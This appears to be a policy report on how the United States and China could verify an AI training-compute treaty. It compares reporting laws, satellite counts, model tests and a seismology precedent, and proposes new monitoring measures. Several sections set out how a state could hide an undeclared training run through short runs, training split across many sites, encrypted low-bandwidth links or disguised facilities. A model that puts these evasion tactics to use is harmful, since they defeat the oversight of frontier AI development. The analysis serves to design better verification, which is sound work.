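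A high test score could still justify asking how a model was trained. If a Chinese company released a model that scored as well as American models known to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and China had declared no run of that size, the United States could ask for an explanation. The company's engineers might have found a training method that needs less compute.

### How the records do on the five tests

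None of these records has a legal mandate behind it. Developers choose what to publish, the index team can only ask them for information, and the Hiroshima reports are voluntary. Testers of open-weight models don't need a mandate because the developer has already published the weights.

Coverage of China is uneven but better than in most of the other sources. The index scored two Chinese companies and the Hiroshima list has none. The tests cover China's leading open-weight models in more detail than Chinese companies' own filings do. The most capable American models have consistently been closed. CAISI tested several of them with some of the safeguards switched off, which a foreign institute could not do without the company's help. These tests reveal more about China than about the United States, whereas incident databases and satellite counts reveal more about the United States.

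Each record depends on different people to keep it going. The index's questions and participants change. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name, so testing has already continued through one change of government. The supply of Chinese weights is less certain. If Beijing adopts its draft export list and refuses licences, foreign testers would lose access to new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are the models a treaty would concern. They would keep the older models, because weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

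The tests are quick. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the joint report on Kimi K3 took a week. The index is much slower. Its 2025 edition covered the models that companies considered their flagships in May and came out in December. But all of these records describe models that have already been trained, so another government could not get a warning from them during a training run.

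The compute estimates are the least independent, because their inputs mostly come from the developer. The tests are much more independent, since the developer supplies the weights but has no part in the testing.

### Whether Beijing would believe an American test

For its own decisions, the US government only needs to trust CAISI. In a treaty dispute, it would also have to persuade other countries, ideally including China, to trust CAISI. China would have reason to doubt it, because CAISI belongs to the same department that runs American export controls on chips. An earlier CAISI evaluation also gave Chinese models a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score", which may interest American buyers but makes the institute look less neutral.

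British agreement would help only a little, because the two institutes work together and Britain is an American ally. According to UK AISI, both institutes also belong to a network of government bodies that compare their testing methods, and the network met in Seoul in July 2026. China was not among the network's founding members.

China could check the results of a public test on an open-weight model by running the same questions on the same weights. Private tests are harder to share because a test loses much of its value once a developer has seen the questions. But private tests were among those that showed V4-Pro to be further behind than DeepSeek's figures suggested. The two governments could each write half of a secret test and have a third country run it on weights that both had identified by a digital fingerprint.

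That would work for DeepSeek and Z.ai as long as they keep publishing their weights. It would not help China with closed American models, because the third country could not run them unless OpenAI or Anthropic shared the weights or gave it special access.

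## How the six sources compare, tested on a hidden training run

No source passes all five tests, and only the EU AI Act clearly passes two.

| Source | Legal mandate | Coverage | Continuity | Timeliness | Independent cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting laws | Partly: state laws bind, but ask nothing about planned runs or chips | No: they cannot compel a laboratory in China | Partly: a new president ended the federal rule; SB 53 survives | No: nobody has to announce a run | No: officials mostly have the company's word |
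| EU AI Act | Yes: developers must notify, and face fines | Partly: Chinese models count only if they reach the EU market | Yes: no single election can repeal it | Partly: notice within two weeks, but slow follow-up | Partly: neither treaty party controls it, but companies supply the facts |
| Chinese and South Korean filings | Partly: companies must file, but not their training compute | Partly: good on public Chinese services only | Partly: stable rules, but officials can stop publishing | No: entries appear months after training | No: China's registries belong to the government under examination |
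| Incident databases | No: reports are voluntary | No: mostly English-language news | Partly: they rely on a few people and funders | No: events can take months to become public | Partly: victims have their own evidence, but the databases share news reports |
| Satellite-based counts | No: though satellites need no permission | Partly: few Chinese sites so far | Partly: they need funders and image suppliers | Partly: early on construction, slow afterwards | Yes for the images, less so for the chip estimates |
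| Public model records | No: developers choose what to publish | Partly: good on open Chinese models, poor on closed American ones | Partly: Beijing could restrict new weights | No: they describe finished models | Partly: tests are independent, compute figures rarely are |

### An 18-day run

Suppose that a Chinese developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and China declares nothing. The site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Huawei's campus at Horinger. (There is no sign that Huawei has done this, but its campus gives a realistic size.) At 40 per cent utilisation:

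81,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^19) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

The run takes about 36 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most leading developers train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but its H100-equivalents also count chips that reach their 8-bit speed only with whole numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists Huawei's Ascend 910C under 16-bit arithmetic, not among the chips that support 8-bit floating point. So 36 days is probably the better figure for a site full of Ascends, and 18 days for one full of Nvidia chips.

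Both are short compared with the reporting intervals. Five 18-day runs would fit between two quarterly reports that the American federal rule would have required. The run would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than two days, and a developer that started its two-week notification period only then could wait until day 16 to notify the Commission. The longest gap in Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger is 267 days, long enough for 14 runs at a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger had only about 19,000 at the time, enough for three runs in that gap. Later gaps have been between 26 and 72 days.

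The next table shows what each source could reveal about the hidden run, and when.

| Source | If the site is in China | If the site is in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting laws | Nothing | The model, if the developer releases it |
| EU AI Act | The model, by about day 16, if the developer plans to sell it in Europe | The same |
| Chinese and South Korean filings | The model, three to eight months after training, if the Chinese public can use it | Almost nothing |
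| Incident databases | Nothing, unless an accident reaches the press | The same, but the press is more likely to hear of it |
| Satellite-based counts | Possibly the site, months before the run | Probably the site, months or years before the run |
| Public model records | The model, about three weeks after release, if the weights are public | The model, after release, if testers can get access |

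No entry in the table shows the training run directly. An EU notification comes closest, since the Commission would learn from it that a large model was in training, though not where. Every entry about a model depends on the developer releasing it or obeying a reporting law. If China kept the model for its own use, the United States might have no evidence except pictures of cooling fans running.

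A verifier could not learn much about the timing from the fans either. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average. Even if the verifier could measure the site's power exactly and saw it rise to full capacity for 18 days, they could not rule out a rush of customers as the cause.

The lapsed federal rule would have done better for a site in the United States. The site's peak of 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second exceeds the rule's threshold for clusters, so the owner would have had to report the site, and the developer the run.

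### A site that nobody has found

Epoch's database covers an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its chance of finding a secret site is probably much lower, because Epoch relies mostly on public leads and a government hiding a data centre would try not to leave any.

Counts of chip sales would not expose the site either. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the hidden site would hold about half a per cent of the total. ChinaTalk's low and high figures for smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, many times the number at the site.

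*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and thermal cameras would probably miss the site unless the water was shallow and calm. Repairs are the main problem, because common ones, such as reseating a network connector or cleaning a fibre, need somebody on site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 81,000 H100s would have about 38 a day.

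Construction would also be easy to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another industry. Their conclusion is not very reassuring, because a good disguise would hide or explain the cooling units, generators and substations that satellite analysts look for.

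### A larger run, or one split across sites

A run of 10^27 operations at the same site would take about 180 days, or nearly a year in 16-bit arithmetic. At least one quarterly report would fall due during the run, and the EU's two-week period would end within the first tenth of it. Employees would also have more time to disclose the run. Rahman points out that the risk of detection grows the longer a run lasts, which gives violators a reason to prefer shorter runs.

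The violator could finish in 18 days by using ten times as many chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis could do it in about two weeks. But a Chinese site with the same mix of chips as Horinger would need about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, which would be very difficult to hide. A run of 10^27 operations at a single site therefore has to be either slow or hard to hide.

Splitting the run across several sites avoids much of this problem. Two halls with 40,500 H100-equivalents each would both have been below the federal rule's cluster threshold. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. If the hidden run used 16 sites of about that size, each would draw about 11 MW, less than xAI's chips draw in that shared Atlanta building.

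Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods work with much slower ones. In these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed updates and average them. Rahman simulated an extreme version in which every site had at most 16 H100-equivalents (the strictest reporting threshold in the literature) and a consumer-grade internet connection. A simulated run of 10^26 FLOP needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware.

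Those sites would contain 75,296 H100s, slightly fewer than the H100-equivalents at the single hidden site, but Rahman allows them up to 740 days instead of 18. The model would also be worse, because small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. It would perform about as well as a model from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in one data centre. The penalties are much smaller with larger sites. If splitting the run across 16 of them wasted half of the computation, the run would take 36 days.

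These figures are uncertain because the largest real run with this family of methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the hidden run, and Rahman's simulator has to extrapolate from smaller experiments. But a government could also use just a few medium-sized sites connected by good fibre. An earlier study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which Rahman summarises, found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of cable.

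Satellite counts and cluster thresholds are poor at detecting a training run split across sites because they cover one site at a time. The AI Act and SB 53 count all the compute that went into a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting the run does not remove the developer's legal duties, but it does make a lie harder to discover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the tactic to dividing up payments to avoid money-laundering checks, and notes that cloud companies would struggle to detect split runs without sharing information about their customers.

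Daley's article in War on the Rocks describes a secret cluster as a detection problem, and a run divided among companies or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Even if a public map showed all 16 sites with their owners' names, the run would go unnoticed if nobody added up the work done at each.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could watch for suspicious data transfers, though it says competent adversaries might evade this monitoring. Rahman is more doubtful. In his simulation, a site can train using less than 40 megabits a second, well below the speed of an average American home connection, and can encrypt its traffic and vary the pattern.

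### Legal powers and national borders

The sources with legal powers stop at a border, although the EU's border is a market, which brings in some foreign developers.

Analysts can easily use satellite images, news reports and tests of open-weight models to study AI work in other countries, but they can't demand an explanation of what they find. An analyst who sees a new building at Horinger can only buy another image and wait. The United States and China can each compel answers from their own companies, but each needs to check the other's companies.

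No source on either side of the border records what known chips are being used for. A site like Horinger could complete 20 training runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or none, and all six groups of sources could look the same.

### When several sources are really one

Two records that agree are good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China has trained an undeclared model. They then read three reports of such a model, each four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the officials should be about 94 per cent sure. If all three repeat the same blog post, the officials should be only 50 per cent sure. A government that might accuse its rival at 94 per cent should ask questions first at 50 per cent.

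This problem is easiest to see in the incident databases, where one company announcement can become an entry in each of them. It is harder to notice in the satellite counts. Epoch calculates its 45 per cent coverage by comparing its sites with its own estimate of worldwide chip sales, which relies on company financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch also often uses related data on chip ownership to guess which chips a building contains. If Huawei's sales figures were wrong, both the estimate for Horinger and the total used to judge the database's coverage could be wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

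The Federation of American Scientists calls satellite imagery a "layer of independent verification", but its study draws on Epoch's project, so it does not independently check Epoch's figures.

A verifier can also be too trusting when several sources share an origin. A developer might declare a figure for training compute to its government, repeat it to the Commission and publish it in a technical report. A database might then copy the figure from the report. The verifier would find four matching records, but all of them would come from the developer.

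The strongest cross-checks, such as Hugging Face's own logs and the conflicting trade statistics of Malaysia and China, come from parties with different interests. Neither was designed for AI verification, and neither would have revealed the hidden run.

### What intelligence agencies already know

Governments may not need public sources to find a site like Horinger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are.

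Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies can recruit employees, intercept messages and break into computers, so they might learn what the chips are doing. They would have many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, without counting most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. But a government could limit a secret project to a small, well-vetted team, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce how many people it needs.

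The American government therefore probably knows more about Chinese data centres than Epoch does. If it only has to decide whether to stay in the agreement, a secret report may be enough. The report is much less useful if the government also has to convince the joint secretariat, the countries that host the chips or a sceptical Congress.

Other countries had no way to judge an American claim about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew (The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). China's foreign ministry replied that it was not aware of the circumstances (Telegraph India's *China's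 DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*).

Releasing more evidence doesn't always settle a dispute. The same month, State Department official Christopher Yeaw gave new details of the nuclear test that the United States says China carried out in 2020. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's test site, and Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

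Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian group that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But he told NPR that he could neither confirm nor deny a test because the signal was weak and came from a single station (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

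The intelligence was still useful in private. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had been holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal, amid doubts that China was observing the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). A government that suspected a hidden training run could also hold private talks, without having to prove its case to anyone else.

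Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence agencies could rely on the strong ones, because the United States and China each have strong reasons to catch the other cheating. But a rival may also have reasons to make a false accusation, or may be wrong. In 2003 the United States presented intercepted conversations and satellite images to the UN Security Council as evidence of Iraq's weapons programmes, and investigators later found no stockpiles.

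Outsiders can sometimes supply evidence that an agency won't. On 12 November 2026, nearly nine months after the official's claim about DeepSeek, Unemployment Labs released *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of published model weights. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs looked for the hardware that would reproduce the traces in ten Chinese models. Six of the models, all released since April, matched Blackwell chips, and tests on physical Blackwells confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

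This evidence does not depend on trusting the American government. It identifies the hardware that created the starting weights, which supports but does not prove the claim that Blackwells also did the training. It does not show where the chips were or how long they ran, and the method needs weights that a violator could keep secret.

An agency can sometimes protect its sources by using public evidence instead. If the United States knew about a secret data centre, it could buy a commercial image of the building and give that to the secretariat with a request for access. It would have no public evidence of an 18-day run inside the building, so it would have to reveal how it knew about the run or ask the other parties to trust its claim.

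## How existing sources could become a monitoring system

When states signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, government scientists had already spent 20 years learning to combine data from seismic stations that their countries had built for their own use. Much of the treaty's monitoring network grew out of that work. The network is therefore the best available example of how separate national sources can become a monitoring system that rival states rely on.

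### How seismologists built the test-ban network

In 1958 experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva and discussed monitoring a nuclear test ban with a new network of 180 "control posts", according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. That network was never built, and the United States instead set up 125 ordinary seismic stations in more than 60 countries. In 1968 it also agreed with Norway to build a very large array of seismometers there, because Norway's geology is good for recording Soviet tests. The agreement allowed open sharing of the data.

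Experts met repeatedly in Geneva but achieved little. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, and asked it to design a monitoring system based on existing and planned stations. Both Soviet and American scientists took part.

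The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, which every station would send routinely. Level II was mostly the full recording, which a station would send only on request. Early on, the participants sent their summaries by telex at about 80 bits a second, which was too slow to exchange all the data.

In the first large trial, in 1984, participants exchanged Level I summaries, mostly over the weather services' network. The second trial, in 1991, also included full recordings. For 42 days, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations to four experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.

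The results were mixed, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Full recordings considerably improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth. Those estimates help to rule out explosions because many earthquakes happen far deeper than anyone can drill. Fewer than 2 per cent of the messages had format errors. But about a fifth of the 65,000 signal reports arrived late, and analysts could not match more than half of them to any event. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, while Africa and South America had very few.

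The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995 with a single data centre near Washington. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) reports that one centre could process all the data on time. Recruiting countries was harder and took much longer than the group had expected, and some joined only with money or technical help from others. The group still needed better ways to prove that data were authentic. After a year, 45 countries were sending data. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) counts 60 participants in all.

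The treaty drew on this trial's stations, software and experts. Most of the stations proposed for its primary seismic network were already taking part in the trial. The trial centre ran until February 2000, and its software moved to Vienna in stages, the last in early 2002. Many of the experts went on to work for the new organisation or represent their governments there. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* defines the network as the facilities listed in one of its annexes, so governments settled which stations belonged to it before they signed.

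The rest of the monitoring system took years. Seismology was the most developed of the four monitoring methods, and the other three networks had much less to build on. According to the CTBTO, the treaty's secretariat started with nine people in March 1997 and had 80 stations in 2005.

Some of the instruments were not ready either. The network needed to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test when solid particles stay trapped. In 1999, three years after the signing, an informal group of developers started the International Noble Gas Experiment to test such equipment. French, Russian, Swedish and American teams each built a system and tested it in their own laboratories. They then tested the four systems side by side in Freiburg, where a German government agency made independent measurements. All four met the minimum requirements, and the group then tested commercial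 versions.

The experiment also found that factories making medical isotopes release much of the background xenon, so a harmless industry can look a little like a nuclear test. AI monitoring has a similar problem, since a surge in customer use can look like a training run.

### Where the comparison with AI stops

Seismologists could start with data that each country collected on its own soil about everybody else. The Norwegian array, for example, could record Soviet explosions. AI regulators mostly hold data about their own countries' companies, and no foreign station could record a training run in Inner Mongolia.

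Seismologists also had plenty to practice on, because the trials used mainly natural earthquakes, which happen without planning and which everyone was willing to discuss. The closest equivalent in AI is a finished training run whose figures are already public, such as DeepSeek-V3's. Two governments could exchange practice declarations for a few such runs and check whether their officials reach the same totals.

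AI governance also can't wait 20 years, but the seismologists' order of work seems worth copying. They agreed on a format and then tested it, all before there was a treaty to verify. People who did not operate the system also evaluated it, which Ringdal considers one of the trial's strengths.

### Five proposals for AI

The proposals below differ most in who could start them.

| Proposal | Sources it would extend | Tests it would improve | Who could start it | Cost in secrecy |
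|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open information | Incident databases, satellite counts, model records, Chinese registries | Coverage and timeliness | Any research group with funding | Very low |
| Voluntary reporting | Public model records | Timeliness | Developers | Low, since they choose what to report |
| Hardware inventories | Satellite counts and the lapsed US rule on clusters | Legal mandate and cross-check | Each government, for its own territory | High |
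| Common format for declarations | AI Act notifications, US laws, Asian filings | Continuity and cross-check | Regulators, or two governments in a trial | Moderate |
| US reports on internal models, plus verification research | US reporting laws | Legal mandate, and later cross-check | Congress and federal agencies | Moderate, as some reports stay confidential |

**An open-source database.** Krawec's most practical proposal is to copy the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's software searches the web for selected keywords and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item with the country, the facility and the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and an AI model ranks the items by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard them. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this. At half an hour each, the work of 16 analysts would add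 up to one full-time job.

An AI version would collect model releases, research papers, patents, company statements and hardware shipping data, and tag each item by country, company, model and chips. Assigning each analyst a set of countries would help with coverage, since someone who reads Chinese could search the Chinese press every week.

I would tag each fact with its original source. Without these tags, a large database would make the problem of repeated sources worse, because a single blog post could appear in it as twenty articles. Even a very good database would have contained nothing about the hidden 18-day run.

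**Voluntary reporting.** The IAEA also lets states report more than they must. A state with an additional protocol must report formally once a year, but it can send extra information monthly or quarterly, which might include shipping routes or trade in material below the reporting limits. Krawec suggests that AI developers could likewise publish summaries of their compute use, red-teaming results and known misuse. She rates this as moderately feasible, because developers already publish reports on their new models and might publish more to head off new laws.

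I am less hopeful, because the IAEA's voluntary scheme adds to duties that already bind states, while an AI scheme would have hardly any to build on. Companies have also become less willing to report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Voluntary reports could still be useful for training runs just below a treaty's threshold, where a developer has little to hide and might want to avoid suspicion.

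Krawec's proposed confidential hardware inventory would list a data centre's AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. It would replace the weakest guess in the satellite counts, the type of chip.

The cooling equipment is the most useful item on the list for a foreign government, which can compare it with satellite images of the roof. Epoch's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, so an inventory that left out half of a site's chips would probably conflict with the images, but one that left out a tenth would not. At a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, the omitted tenth could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about six months.

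I think governments could start before a central body exists to demand these lists. The United States and China could each order inventories at home for their own purposes and decide later whether to exchange them. The Defense Production Act probably already gives an American president enough power to order one.

**A common format for declarations.** Governments now ask for different facts about the same runs. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while the American and South Korean laws and China's draft export list use 10^26. A common form could start with five facts:

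| Fact | Closest existing record |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | EU notification; Chinese filing, after release |
| Expected training compute | EU notification, to show that the model passes the threshold |
| Start and end dates | EU documentation gives the training time, but not in advance |
| Location of the chips | The lapsed US order, for large clusters |
| Number and type of chips | EU documentation on computing resources |

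The form would also have to define its terms, because figures are hard to compare unless everyone counts in the same way, as is the case with China's official capacity totals. Governments would have to decide whether fine-tuning counts towards the total, and which country declares a run when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia.

The seismologists' two levels would suit this well. The five facts would be Level I, which every party sends before each large run. Logs and other detailed records would be Level II, which a party supplies only when something looks wrong. Level I would reveal the timing and size of each party's runs, but that is the purpose of the reference agreement.

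A common format would also make it possible to match records automatically. In the notification scheme the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a cloud provider could check a developer's notice much more easily if both used the same form. The board compares this check to the one airlines must make of passenger lists.

Regulators could adopt the form before they have permission to exchange the data it collects. For example, Beijing could add a box for training compute to its export register. The form would also keep data comparable when a federal law replaces a state law, but it would not ensure that declarations are true.

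The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to prepare for AI systems that do AI research. Its paper *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes steps that should be worth taking even if such systems turn out to be less dangerous than people fear. Two of the seven areas it covers are relevant to monitoring.

The first is transparency. They want Congress to require companies to report incidents and explain how they manage the risks of automated research. They point to the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover models that are never released. Both bills would cover the internal models that are hardest to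 see from outside, but neither would require developers to give notice of a planned run. Both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The other area is verification, where Fist and colleagues want to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other. This technology could eventually show what known chips are doing, which none of the six existing sources records, but it wouldn't extend any of those sources. The research would also be useful without a treaty, because much of the same hardware would help protect models from theft and sabotage, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

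### Who could run a first trial

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The channel could be quite useful to a verifier because a government could use it to ask privately about a case like the Hugging Face attack before it is sure enough to accuse anyone. But incidents come after training, so the channel would give no warning of a training run unless the governments also used it for declarations. The dialogue would be a natural place to agree on a trial exchange.

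The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel summarises existing research in an annual report, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It can therefore use anything public, including an open-source database if somebody builds one, but it can't make a government or a company hand over data. The Group of Scientific Experts couldn't do that either, but its members came from governments and national institutions, so they could bring their own countries' stations into the trials.

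Some members of the network of national AI institutes hold better data, and some have tested closed models under agreements with the developers. Those agreements and the institutes' own governments determine what they can share with each other. China was not a founding member of the network, whereas the seismologists' group was open to every member of the disarmament conference, and other states could ask to join.

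Researchers have started to meet without waiting for governments. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop on treaty verification that the Future of Life Institute initiated and about 40 people attended. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. Seismologists were in roughly the same position in 1973, capable but without a mandate.

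### Daley's argument about secrecy

Every proposal that improves on public data requires someone to reveal more. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that this may be the main obstacle, because each gain in assurance can expose something valuable.

The argument starts from a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to see and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may sit in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley puts AI data centres in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. To check whether a run stayed below a limit, a monitor may need to see the chip inventory, how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used, and the network traffic. The monitor could also learn from this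 information how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work.

Better analysis makes this worse. A series of harmless-looking totals can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages can reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The other side can also keep the data and reanalyze them later with better AI. If the parties respond by disclosing less, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In Daley's view, solving one of these problems can therefore aggravate another.

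Daley proposes "filterability" as the standard. Monitoring should separate the answer to whether a party is complying from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The article calls it a conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a determined state.

Fist and colleagues offer a partial reply, though they are writing about public disclosure rather than treaties. They think most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the industry-wide figures on how AI improves, so publishing them would probably not change the balance between the two countries. Fist and colleagues would still withhold some new breakthroughs. Their answer is reasonable for scientific trends, but it doesn't address the location of military computing.

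### Checking a workload without seeing it

Engineers who are trying to build the filter offer a stronger reply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, so the tools' designers can choose what they reveal. Confidential computing, in which a chip runs only code that both sides have approved, can already be used on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. For highly sensitive work, the Oxford group expects that data centres will need serious investment in security.

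*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies less on the chips. It works roughly like this:

1. Taps on the network between the computers capture evidence of each workload.
2. The operator commits to this evidence, so that it can't change it later, but keeps the readable version.
3. The verifier picks random pieces and asks the operator to bring them into a secure environment.
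4. That environment checks the pieces, partly by running the calculations again, and releases only a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

This comes close to what Daley asks for, since the agreed format serves as the filter. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, because several machines would repeat the calculations and both sides would physically monitor the system.

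Random sampling also keeps the number of exposed pieces small. An 18-day run is about 5 per cent of a site's work in a year. If every workload leaves evidence and a check always detects a false piece, checking 60 random pieces gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the run. If the run is split across ten sites of that size, it makes up about 0.5 per cent of their combined work, and the verifier needs about 600 pieces in total, which is still a tiny part of what the chips did. Sampling cannot detect a run at an undeclared site.

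It may be a while before training can be verified this way. A reply to a reader in the comments on the design suggests starting with inference, the everyday use of finished models, and auditing models after training until methods for checking the training itself are ready.

Some simpler methods could be ready sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year's notice, engineers could secure devices that limit connections to 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, copying out a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers would take about five years. Rahman's simulated distributed training needed up to 40 megabits a second, 400 times as much. Such a device would reveal almost nothing secret, because it measures how much data passes and doesn't need to read it. The limit would suit data halls that a government has declared for inference only, but not sites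 where declared training takes place.

Other methods are less ready. Re-running a sample of a model's outputs would probably work, but it is unclear whether inspectors could keep hidden messages below 1 per cent of the traffic. Wiping the chips' memory to remove a half-trained model may be impractical, since more than 99.99 per cent of the memory on a server rack must be erased. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

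Even a perfect filter would not fully address Daley's concern, because the answers themselves reveal some information. If 100 sites each gave one yes-or-no answer a month, the other side would collect 1,200 answers a year, which is very little to study. The verifier's follow-up questions would reveal more, because a request for more records from a particular building shows the inspected state what the other side already suspects.
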